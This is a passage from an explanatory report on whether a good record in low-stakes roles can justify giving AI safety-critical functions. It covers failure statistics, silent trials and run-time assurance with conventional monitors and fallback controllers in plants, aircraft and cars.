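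EASA classifies AI by its authority and treats safety impact as an additional criterion, much as the three nuclear regulators put significance and autonomy on separate axes. An operator who raises only authority or only safety impact at a time also has a better chance of telling which change caused a new problem.

### Should AI stay out of safety functions permanently?

A stricter position than staging is that AI should never perform a safety function, however well it does elsewhere. The argument is clearest for the chemical plant, where the existing shutdown only compares one temperature with one limit. An AI could hardly do this better, and it would introduce failures that nobody can list in advance. Years of good service in the plant's offices would not change this. The owner can also get most of the commercial benefit by using the AI only in the controller.

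The European Cockpit Association, which speaks for pilots, takes a similar position in the Halldale article, but focuses on limiting AI's autonomy. It wants humans to be the only decision-makers and, given the technology's present maturity, cautions against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also wants AI in safety systems to meet the same certification standards as any other system, which implies that some AI could be admitted.

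The association does consider "black boxes" unsuitable for such uses. These are systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. If regulators applied this view strictly, they would exclude many neural networks from safety systems for as long as the networks remained opaque.

The best argument against permanently excluding AI from safety roles is that some hazards have no simple test. A thermometer can detect an overheated vessel, but pilots have to look through the window for small aircraft without radio transponders, and they sometimes miss one on a collision course. A camera with a trained model might see it in time. EASA says in its 2026 conference paper that some AI allows safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve.

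Machine learning has already contributed to one safety function, airborne collision avoidance. The FAA reports that the latest standards, ACAS X, use weighted risk models developed through machine learning. The earlier system's designers built its algorithms around particular scenarios. This precedent counts against a ban on everything machine learning has produced, but it concerns learning during design, so it does not show that an AI that keeps learning in flight would be acceptable.

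Permanently excluding AI from safety roles is therefore hard to defend as a general rule, but it remains sensible wherever a simple device can do the job. How often a simple device can do it depends on how engineers design the system.

### What does waiting cost?

Staging protects people from a bad AI, but it also delays the benefits if the AI is good. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* reports that the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators list doing tasks in hazardous areas, to reduce the risk to workers, as a possible benefit of AI. Workers continue to do those tasks by hand while an operator gathers evidence in non-safety roles.

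A glove box is a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves that let workers handle radioactive or toxic material inside. A sharp object can pierce a glove and contaminate the worker. An AI-guided robot could do the job without anyone's hands in the cabinet, but it would have a safety role from the first day because it might drop a container or break the seal.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has five contaminations a year. A robot that works as hoped would reduce the number to one, while a robot with an undiscovered fault would raise it to 20. Trying the robot in a harmless role for two years would allow eight contaminations that a working robot would have prevented, but using a faulty one immediately would cause 15 extra contaminations a year.

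Let *p* be the probability that the robot is good. The expected number of contaminations in a year of immediate use is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 20.

This is below five only if *p* is greater than 15/19, or about 79 per cent, so the plant would need to be fairly confident in the robot to justify skipping the trial.

The threshold falls if the plant can reverse its decision quickly. If supervisors would notice a faulty robot and withdraw it after three months, the robot would cause five contaminations that year and nine months of manual work would add 3.75, for a total of 8.75. Immediate use then has the lower expected number of contaminations if *p* is above about 48 per cent. People who disagree about whether to wait may therefore disagree mainly about how likely the AI is to be good and how soon anyone would find out if it were not.

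Those who favour waiting have a strong reply. Whether an AI would save lives depends on how often it fails, and the trial is needed because that evidence is missing. The trial need not take years or involve an unrelated task. The plant could have the robot handle harmless powder in an identical cabinet, which is almost the same work in a non-safety role. That would give better evidence than having it pack boxes in a warehouse, and it could delay the real use by much less.

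The reply is weaker when present practice is more dangerous. If workers suffered 25 contaminations a year, even the faulty robot would be an improvement, and the plant would need only a rough estimate of its failure rate. A count of contaminated workers can also leave out rarer and larger harms. A robot that breaches the cabinet might release material into the room or beyond it, so using the robot too early might harm people besides the workers, who are the ones harmed by delay.

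Some safety benefits may be available without removing an existing protection. If a new overrun alert fails to sound, pilots are roughly where they were before, as long as they have not come to depend on it. False alerts can still cause harm, for example by prompting an unnecessary manoeuvre, so the alert needs its own assessment. But adding a warning is easier to justify early than replacing a protection that works, and this is the best argument for the Aerospace Industries Association's inclusion of safety-enhancing systems.

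### Do critical systems need different methods?

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that critical systems need different methods, not just more effort. They are writing about engineering in general, but their view challenges the idea of moving AI in stages from everyday roles to safety-critical ones. If everyday and critical systems differ in kind, an operator could complete every everyday stage and be no closer to a safety role.

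Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers' confidence in critical software rests on a strong understanding of how the implementation works and how it interacts with its surroundings. For machine learning, engineers mostly have to test from the outside, with random inputs, deliberate attacks and robustness checks. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods provide very low confidence. More months of service would add more outside evidence of this kind, but not the missing understanding.

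The history of aviation strengthens the objection. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the failures, including those of the 737 MAX, to the requirements themselves. Requirements are specific to a function and its setting, so using an AI to forecast fuel purchases for five years does not help engineers judge whether the requirements for a flight-control function are complete.

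That history comes from conventional software, though, which engineers know how to verify. Learned software is difficult to verify, as Bloomfield and Rushby also point out. Implementation faults may therefore cause a larger share of future accidents, and experience in a harmless role can expose some of those faults. Service evidence could be worth more for AI than it was for older software, even if it remains far from enough.

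The FAA's version of staging offers a better reply to Bloomfield and Rushby's objection. The FAA agrees that existing guidance for software and complex electronics is inadequate for learned AI and that new assurance methods are necessary. It wants to develop those methods through experience at low criticality. Engineers would use harmless roles to learn how to assure AI, then apply what they learned, with greater rigour, to a separate case for the safety role. The objection defeats the argument that an AI qualifies for a safety role by behaving well in a harmless one, but the FAA does not rely on that argument.

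The FAA wants light requirements at the lowest levels so that companies will take part, but projects with light requirements give nobody practice in the demanding methods needed at the highest levels. The means of compliance that EASA still lacks are for objectives at those highest levels, and even many successful low-level projects might not produce them. To develop them, some operators would have to apply critical-system methods to an AI whose failure would do little harm. They might write full safety requirements for its intended future role, analyse the hazards of that role, and build and test an independent monitor. An operator that planned to use the AI only in the harmless role would have little commercial reason to pay for this work, so regulators or research funders might have to.

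## How much does good service in a low-stakes role prove?

An operator who wants to promote an AI on its record has to estimate from that record how often the AI would fail in the new role. If the record contains no failures, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. This upper bound is useful for modest claims, but it depends on conditions that usually no longer hold when the role changes.

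### The 3/n rule

Suppose an AI fails on each demand with probability *p*, whatever happened on the other demands. The probability that it gets through *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) almost equals −*p*, so

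*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 demands without a failure, the upper limit on *p* is 0.003, or about one failure in 333 demands. The AI may be much better than that, but nobody can tell from the record alone. The limit means that an AI with a higher *p* would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20, which is not the same as a 95 per cent chance that *p* is lower. A single failure among the 1,000 demands would raise the limit to about 0.0047.

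An operator can also use the rule in reverse to find how many demands without a failure would bring the limit down to the top of each integrity level's band.

| Safety integrity level | Highest failure probability allowed | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.01 | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

Clean demands do not replace the disciplined development that each level also requires.

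The rule applies only if the demands in the record have the same mix as the demands the AI will meet, their outcomes are independent, the AI stays the same, and someone is certain to notice any failure.

### Where testing runs out

Some functions must work continuously and may fail dangerously no more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this limit. That would take one unit about 342,000 years, or 10,000 units running day and night about 34 years.

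NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a target ten times stricter per hour. They calculated that a test would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Such equipment is expensive, so they expected testers would rarely have more than ten units.

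Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't solve the problem, because testers have to wait longer to see rarer faults. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs from an earlier debugging experiment, fitted a trend to the falling failure rates and extended it to the target. Finding just the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Systems that seldom have to act are easier to test. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a day could meet the same target after 1.32 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They call this figure optimistic, partly because testers must also check each answer, which can take longer than running the test.

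*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies Bayesian reasoning to the problem, updating a prior belief as evidence comes in. An observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give it an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but needs an even chance of a million must more or less believe the program is that reliable before testing begins.

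Requirements this strict can be justified. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a critical system fails at a rate of once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that the basic message of their earlier work still held. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, although other authors had credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but this left more doubt about whether the test equipment and the method of deciding which answers were right could be trusted.

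According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating level 4 software, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Winther and Fredriksen hold that engineers cannot base assurance on testing alone, so they must understand or control the inner workings of a safety-critical AI. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators write that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of their safety.

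For the strictest roles, this follows from the arithmetic. It is less obvious for level 1 or 2, because a few hundred demands without a failure would support the required failure probability, and the formula doesn't include the AI's complexity. Complexity still matters because it makes it hard to know which differences between situations affect the AI, and therefore whether the tested demands represent the real ones.

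### When the mix of situations changes

An AI's failure probability is an average over the situations it meets, weighted by how often each occurs. It can therefore change when those frequencies change, even if the AI stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini noted the same effect in ordinary software: an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. In 1993 engineers had no way to measure how stressful one environment was compared with another, so they could not use tests in one to predict reliability in the other.

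A good example to work through is the nuclear regulators' fire-detecting camera, which someone proposes moving from an auxiliary building to a room full of safety-related equipment. The regulators give no figures, so the ones here are invented.

Suppose the model has judged 10,000 scenes in the auxiliary building and got every one right. Most showed either no fire or a fire in rubbish or packaging. Only 100 showed fires like those that could start in the equipment room, such as a cable smouldering inside a cabinet.

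The upper limit on the error probability is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent, for the old mix of scenes. Only the 100 similar fires count for the new role, so the limit there is 3/100, or 3 per cent. That is a hundred times higher and low enough only for integrity level 1. Level 2 would need about 300 relevant successes, so the plant would have to add 200 more without a miss, and level 3 would need about 3,000.

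Of the other 9,900 results, the scenes without fire are evidence about false alarms, and the rubbish fires show that the model can recognise some flames. But a model could be right about all of them and still miss smouldering cables. If it missed 2 per cent of these, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of detecting all 100 cable fires, because 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13. A faultless record in the auxiliary building is therefore compatible with a miss rate that would be unacceptable at level 2.

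Someone also has to decide which scenes resemble the new ones. A fire engineer might match them by fuel and smoke, while the model may be reacting to the colour of the wall behind the smoke. The regulators advise checking the conditions in which the developers trained the model and how those conditions limit its use. In their second example, the change looks even smaller. A plant takes a model that inspects welds in one kind of metal and uses it on another kind in different surroundings. The regulators also warn that the developers of an AI for non-safety use may not have followed the rigorous standards that safety applications require, so the model may have omissions that never showed up in its old role.

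A well-run plant has very few fires, so work in the equipment room will hardly ever provide the missing evidence. The plant would have to stage fires, for instance in a mock-up of the room with the same cabinets and lighting.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know more about a system than its service record shows. They may have reviewed its design, tested it in simulation or built similar systems. Bayesian reasoning lets them combine this knowledge with the service record, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which describes how likely every possible failure rate is. Few engineers could justify one, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the conclusion too optimistic.

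In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that are easier to defend than a full prior distribution, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the failure probability is below one in 10,000". The assessor then calculates the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, describe how prior confidence in a system can reduce the amount of safe operation needed to support a safety claim. Under a standard statistical analysis, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no worse than the average American driver. A conservative Bayesian analysis reduces this to 69 million miles, but only if the assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the car is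 a hundred times safer than that target. Someone has to justify that prior belief before the driving starts.

A small doubt can dominate an estimate of how likely a system is to fail. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers engineers who are 90 per cent sure that a failure probability is one in ten million, but see a 10 per cent chance that it is one in 100. The weighted average is about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. Operating without failures then lowers the estimate, because a system that failed once in 100 missions would soon fail.

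A developer's earlier successes could also support a prior belief, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a few successes support it only weakly. If an assessor starts from ignorance and a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, the expected probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and no convincing measure of similarity existed when they wrote.

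### Bootstrapping confidence

Companies often run a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this bootstrapping and first published a mathematical treatment of it in 2021. They ask how much longer the system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an acceptable level, rather than what its failure rate is. They call this remaining time the confidence horizon.

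In the simplest version, the assessor states only the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault and so would never cause this kind of mishap. If the system does have a fault, the method assumes the least favourable failure rate. This is an intermediate rate, because a fault that caused very frequent failures would probably have been noticed already, and one that caused very rare failures would hardly matter in the period ahead.

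Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the system has no fault, and it then handles 1,000 demands without a mishap. By Bishop and colleagues' formula, the worst case for the next 5,000 demands is a fault that causes a mishap about once in 2,700 demands. Such a fault has about a 69 per cent chance of staying hidden for 1,000 demands, but only an 11 per cent chance for 6,000. Even on this worst-case assumption, the assessor can be 94 per cent confident that the next 5,000 demands will pass without a mishap.

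Bishop and colleagues also calculate how much prior confidence an assessor needs to be 95 per cent confident about periods of different lengths.

| Future operation, compared with past operation | Prior confidence needed that there is no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 50 per cent |
| The same amount | 82 per cent |
| Five times as much | 92 per cent |
| 100 times as much | 95 per cent |

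For a short period ahead, a clean record can raise an assessor's confidence from 50 per cent to a high level. For a period 100 times longer than the record, the assessor must start out 95 per cent confident to end up 95 per cent confident, so the record adds almost nothing.

A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster. If the horizon is five times the amount of past operation and the number of vehicles stays constant, one clean year supports another five. If vehicles instead enter service at a steady rate, one clean year supports only about another year and a half, because each later month contains more driving. Bishop and colleagues simulate a fleet of five vehicles that runs for two years and then gains ten a month. The horizon drops to 10 months when the expansion begins. If the fleet gains only three a month for the first year, the horizon drops to 15.4 months instead.

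Aircraft makers can reason similarly. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type makes perhaps 1,000 flights before certification but may make a hundred million or more in its lifetime. Test flights cannot justify confidence in that whole lifetime, but they may justify confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then helps to justify confidence in the next six.

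The method works only if the system stays the same and past demands come from the same mix as future ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter safety. A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault. They defend this as reasonable early on, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a vehicle that should have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres.

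The greatest difficulty for AI is justifying the initial belief that the system very probably has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this belief plausible for a very simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes a mining truck when something is in its path, but they do not expect it to be plausible for a self-driving car on public roads. For such a car, they suggest starting with the belief that the accident rate is very low, which works approximately for a short early period.

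In their example, a decision maker is 80 per cent sure that the car causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90 per cent confidence that the test period will pass without one. The test period can then be three times as long as past operation, measured in vehicle-months. One car could run for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. Those 13 vehicle-months would support 39 more, or about 4.3 months with nine cars. They accept this threefold rule as an approximation for only about the first 100 vehicle-months.

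Bootstrapping therefore gives numbers for staged release, in which the AI keeps the same role while more people use it. It does not justify moving an AI from a harmless role to a safety role, because the two roles rarely present the same mix of demands.

### Carrying part of a record into a new setting

An assessor can keep some credit for earlier experience if there is good reason to think the new setting is no worse. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) work out how much credit to keep. They ask what a self-driving car's operation in a city in autumn and winter proves about its operation there in spring and summer.

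The assessor wants to know how likely it is that the car fails in no more than one in 1,000 summer traffic scenarios. The assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios, 80 per cent confident of the same for summer, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. In the example, 14 per cent of winter scenarios are adverse, against 9 per cent in summer.

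After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter experience, the conservative estimate is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from an earlier winter raises it to about 89.9 per cent. Roughly 120 extra summer scenarios would raise it by the same amount, so each winter scenario is worth about an eighth of a summer one. The value of winter evidence also levels off, because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

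This is a favourable case for reuse because the car, the city and the task are unchanged and the new conditions are easier. Promotion to a safety role usually changes the task and may make conditions harder. In the fire-camera example, the plant would have to argue that smouldering cables are no harder to detect than burning packaging, but it seems at least as likely that they are harder. If the assessor cannot defend the belief that the new role is no worse, this method gives the old record no credit.

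Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the software fixed. They leave to future work the case where the setting and the system both change, as happens when an operator retrains an AI for a new role.

### Updates, unnoticed failures and repeated cases

Even in an unchanged setting, a clean record can prove less than it seems to, partly because the AI in service today may not be the version that produced the record. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 demands a month for a year and its developer updates it every month. The record then contains 12,000 clean demands, which would give a limit of 0.025 per cent. But the current version has handled only the last 1,000, so its limit is 0.3 per cent.

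The operator can count the months of service before an update only with evidence that the update did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Bishop and colleagues add that with machine learning, repeated repairs may make the failure probability rise and fall without clearly improving. The nuclear regulators warn that retraining can introduce new biases or fit a model too closely to its new examples. But leaving the model unchanged is also risky, because the plant's data may drift away from the data the model learned from.

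A clean record proves less if some failures go unnoticed. If people notice only a fraction *d* of failures, a clean record over *n* tasks limits the rate of noticed failures to 3/*n*, but the rate of all failures only to 3/(*n* × *d*). An AI that sorts 3,000 maintenance reports without a complaint seems to have an error probability below 0.1 per cent, but if the staff would notice only one error in ten, the limit is 1 per cent.

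People check less in a low-stakes role, so *d* may be small, and the errors they overlook may be the ones that matter. For example, staff will probably notice an urgent report that sends them to a healthy valve, but if a report of a faulty valve goes to the routine queue, they may notice nothing until the valve fails. An operator can estimate *d* by having someone check a random sample of outputs, or by planting reports with known answers.

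Correlated cases reduce the number of independent demands. Suppose the fire camera's 100 successes came from 20 staged fires, with five images of each. If the model recognises a fire in one image, it will probably recognise it in the other four. In the worst case, the plant has only 20 independent demands. The exact formula then gives a limit of about 14 per cent, which is too high even for level 1.

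Bishop and colleagues think that treating a vehicle's trips as independent is a tolerable approximation if mishaps are rare. This approximation is less reassuring when most of the data come from a few events. Counting fires, patients or journeys is safer than counting images, readings or seconds.

### Running the AI silently in the target role

An operator can avoid much of the mismatch with a silent trial, which runs the AI in the intended safety role without using its answers. The AI receives the live inputs while the existing system or staff carry on as before, and its outputs are recorded and later compared with what turned out to be true. This counts as a non-safety role if the AI cannot send anything to the equipment or slow down the systems that supply its data, and if the people doing the work cannot see its outputs.

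A silent trial tests the AI under real operating conditions, including the dirty lenses and missing values that a prepared test set may lack. It also gives a fairer comparison with people, because they make their judgments without seeing the AI's. The operator should freeze the AI's version and set the standard for success before the trial, so that nobody can explain away a bad result.

The time needed depends on how often the relevant cases occur. Suppose a hospital wants an AI to detect collapsed lungs on chest scans, and 2 per cent of its scans show one. Collecting 300 cases would take 15,000 scans, or 150 days at 100 scans a day. If the AI misses none of the 300, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1 per cent. Reaching a limit of 0.1 per cent would take more than four years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

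Some emergencies are too rare for a trial to show how reliably an AI would respond. A plant that needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years could run an AI alongside its shutdown system for a decade and encounter only one emergency. The trial would still give a good estimate of how often the AI would have shut the plant down for no reason, but the evidence about missed emergencies would have to come from simulated or staged ones.

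A silent AI also cannot influence what happens next. This matters little for reading a scan, because the AI's answer does not change the patient's lung, but it matters a great deal for driving. If 30,000 cars each covered 10,000 miles in a year with a silent AI on board, they would together pass 275 million miles, but people would have done the driving. If the AI would have braked later than the driver did, engineers can record the difference but cannot see whether a crash would have followed. They also cannot see the situations that the AI's own driving would have created.

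The trial provides equally little evidence about how people would respond to the AI. A radiologist might ignore a correct warning, or look less carefully at scans that the AI has passed. The hospital would need a separate study in which staff see the AI's outputs, with enough supervision to protect patients.

If an operator wants to promote an AI to safety-critical use, a silent trial is still usually better evidence than service in an unrelated harmless role. But a silent trial produces no business benefit while it runs, which may be why an operator would prefer to give the AI a useful job in the meantime.

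### What low-stakes service can teach

An operator doesn't need a representative sample to learn that a kind of failure exists. If the fire camera once mistakes steam for smoke in the auxiliary building, engineers can test for the same error wherever there is steam. They also add the error to the hazard analysis for the new role, even though it may be more or less frequent there than in the auxiliary building.

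Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to first expose the faults that cause frequent failures, after which progress slows. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. An operator can therefore expect a year of ordinary service to reveal many of the AI's frequent problems, but should not treat the resulting list as complete.

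Staff can also learn from ordinary service what the AI needs to keep working. They find out how often someone has to clean the camera, how quickly accuracy falls when the lighting changes, and whether they can return to the previous version after a bad update. They may discover that two sensors use different units, or that people labelled the training images inconsistently. Much of this depends more on the equipment and the organisation than on the role, so it is more likely than a failure rate to still apply in safety-critical use.

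Low-stakes service can also give an operator strong grounds to reject an AI, and rejection requires much less evidence than approval. Suppose the fire camera had missed five of the 100 relevant fires. If its true miss rate were 1 per cent, five or more misses would happen only about three times in 1,000, so the plant could rule out level 2 without staging another 200 fires. The decision would be sound as long as the fires were independent and those in the equipment room were no easier to detect.

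## Can a separate safety system keep the AI out of the safety role?

Experience in a harmless role seldom shows that an AI is reliable enough for a safety role. Designers can sometimes avoid needing to show this by giving the AI the useful work and leaving safety to a protective layer. This is a separate and usually simpler system that keeps the plant or vehicle safe when the main controller goes wrong. The chemical plant with an AI controller and a fixed-limit shutdown has this design.

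Winther and Fredriksen favour this design partly because people usually want AI in such systems for reasons other than safety. They work through two upgrades, one to a plant that already has an independent safety function and one to a system that has none.

### A plant with an independent shutdown

The plant starts with a control system that seldom triggers the shutdown, and engineers have already assured the shutdown. They add the AI and a monitor, and keep the old control logic on standby. In each cycle of the control loop, the monitor checks the state of the plant and gives either the AI or the old logic control of the next cycle.

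For example, if the vessel normally runs at 80°C and the shutdown acts at 120°C, the monitor might switch to the old logic at 100°C. The old logic then adds coolant, and the shutdown cuts off the raw material only if the temperature still reaches 120°C.

The monitor could instead check each of the AI's commands before it reaches the valves. It would then reject every command outside its rules, including good ones that a conventional controller would never have found. Checking the plant's state gives the AI more freedom but leaves less time to correct a mistake.

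When Google let an AI control the cooling of its data centres, it checked the AI's commands. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that each command must satisfy limits set by the operators, and that the local control system then checks it against its own limits. Google also kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings as a result.

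Winther and Fredriksen conclude that, for the plant with a shutdown, the owner's only new safety task is to show that the AI and the monitor do not affect the shutdown. The monitor and the old logic are there for reliability, to prevent unnecessary shutdowns. The AI can keep learning in service because the safety argument does not depend on what it has learned.

Winther and Fredriksen also assume that the old controller does not place too many demands on the shutdown, and the owner has to show that the AI does not either.

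### A system without a separate safety function

In the other upgrade, the old control logic has always managed safety itself, so it must now serve as the safe fallback. Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that the engineers have to support:

1. The monitor detects when the system leaves its defined bounds, and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old logic can avoid an unsafe state when it receives control.
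3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old logic to fail.

The old logic's service record gives limited support for the second claim. That record comes from years of keeping conditions normal, but as a fallback the old logic takes over only after the AI has brought the system close to danger. This is a different operational profile, and Winther and Fredriksen accept that engineers must show the old logic remains safe in its new job.

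Whether the upgrade is feasible depends mainly on how fast the system can change. A large tank that warms by a few degrees an hour leaves plenty of time to switch controllers, but a car may leave less than a second.

The monitor and the old logic also have to be far more reliable in a plant without a shutdown. In a hypothetical plant, the AI drifts towards the limit ten times a year, and the owner will accept one accident in 10,000 years. With a shutdown that fails once in 1,000 demands, the monitor and the old logic can fail in at most one handover in 100. Without the shutdown, they can fail in at most one in 100,000. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 300 handovers without a failure to support the first figure and about 300,000 to support the second.

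Engineers therefore need more than trials to support the claims. Winther and Fredriksen suggest control barrier functions, mathematical conditions on a controller's commands that keep a system inside a safe region. A proof based on these functions can cover every state in the region, including untested ones, but it depends on an accurate model of the system.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers call this arrangement of a monitor and a trusted fallback "run-time assurance" because it checks safety while the system is running instead of proving in advance that the main controller is safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits the Simplex architecture with formalising the pairing of a high-performance controller with a verified baseline controller.

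The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system for avoiding ground collisions then rolled the wings level, pulled the aircraft up and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

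That system didn't need an explanation of what had gone wrong in the pilot's mind. Similarly, engineers can verify a monitor and fallback without understanding the AI they protect against. They also don't have to repeat the work each time a developer updates the AI, which removes much of the difficulty with retraining.

The monitor must act while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are within the safety limits from states in which the controller can keep the system within them. A car traveling at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time.

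The monitor has to intervene early enough for the car to stop. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop. If the handover takes half a second, the car covers another 14 metres before braking, so the monitor must act at least about 62 metres from an obstacle. On a wet road that halves the braking, the total distance rises to about 110 metres. If the monitor assumed a dry road and acted at 62 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 70 km/h.

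Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model behind it. Engineers can allow for the difference by assuming the worst road the car might meet, but the monitor will then intervene more often when there is no danger. Hobbs and colleagues also say that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

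In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested an AI that ran the cooling plants at two sites, saving about 9 per cent of the energy at one and 13 per cent at the other. They could guarantee limits on the AI's commands, such as the range of a temperature setting, but not on what the plant would do next, because the AI had to predict that and could be wrong. The building's own management system therefore checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment.

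### The case for trusting the AI as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue generally for layered protection in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They consider it infeasible to understand machine learning well enough for high assurance, so they would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, components that check its behaviour and intervene. At least the last guard should be conventional and well assured.

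The clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An AI can fly it because a conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave the block, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change a project to make such a safeguard possible. For example, running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track, instead of a road shared with pedestrians, removes the need for AI to detect them.

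Cars on public roads are harder to protect with a separate safety system, because a conventional check on a planned manoeuvre usually relies on an AI's model of the surroundings, as the collision avoidance in the shared-camera example does.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difficulty with the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona on 18 March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software for predicted paths would also have lacked a correct prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of combining sensor data particularly poor, but they say nobody knows how to assure its better replacements either.

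A guard with its own radar and simple braking rules avoids this weakness but covers fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a classification of American road accidents with 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A simple guard may also brake hard for a cardboard box that the main system had correctly classified as harmless.

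Their answer is to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. The control system runs the reactor efficiently, a limitation system steps in to keep it running within a safe range, and a shutdown system guarantees a safe stop. In a car, a second AI built differently from the first could do the limitation system's job. Its purpose would be to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate, so it would not need strong assurance. The safety claim would still have to depend on the conventional emergency system.

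It is hard to support that claim by combining two different AIs. If each failed once in 10,000 situations and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million. But if one situation in 100,000 were hard enough to make both fail, they would fail together at least a thousand times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers cannot feasibly validate that such failures are independent, although they can justify modest confidence in it.

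In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby urge policymakers to encourage or require external monitoring, diversity, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms, especially for high-risk uses. They concede that a guard may need AI when the task is to perceive the surroundings. For such tasks, layering reduces but does not eliminate the trust people must place in AI.

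### Do AI failures then affect only reliability?

For a plant with a separate shutdown, the frequency of accidents is roughly

demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

The AI can increase how often the shutdown is needed without changing the shutdown itself, as in the nuclear regulators' example of reduced turbine maintenance. It can also increase the chance that the shutdown fails when needed, by creating demands that the shutdown handles badly. The table adds two hypothetical cases of this kind to the earlier example of a shutdown that normally fails once in 1,000 demands.

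| Controller | Demands per year | Probability that the shutdown fails | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10,000 years |
| AI, with the same kinds of demand | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| AI, with one demand in 100 due to a fault that also disables the shutdown | 1 | 0.011 | 90 years |
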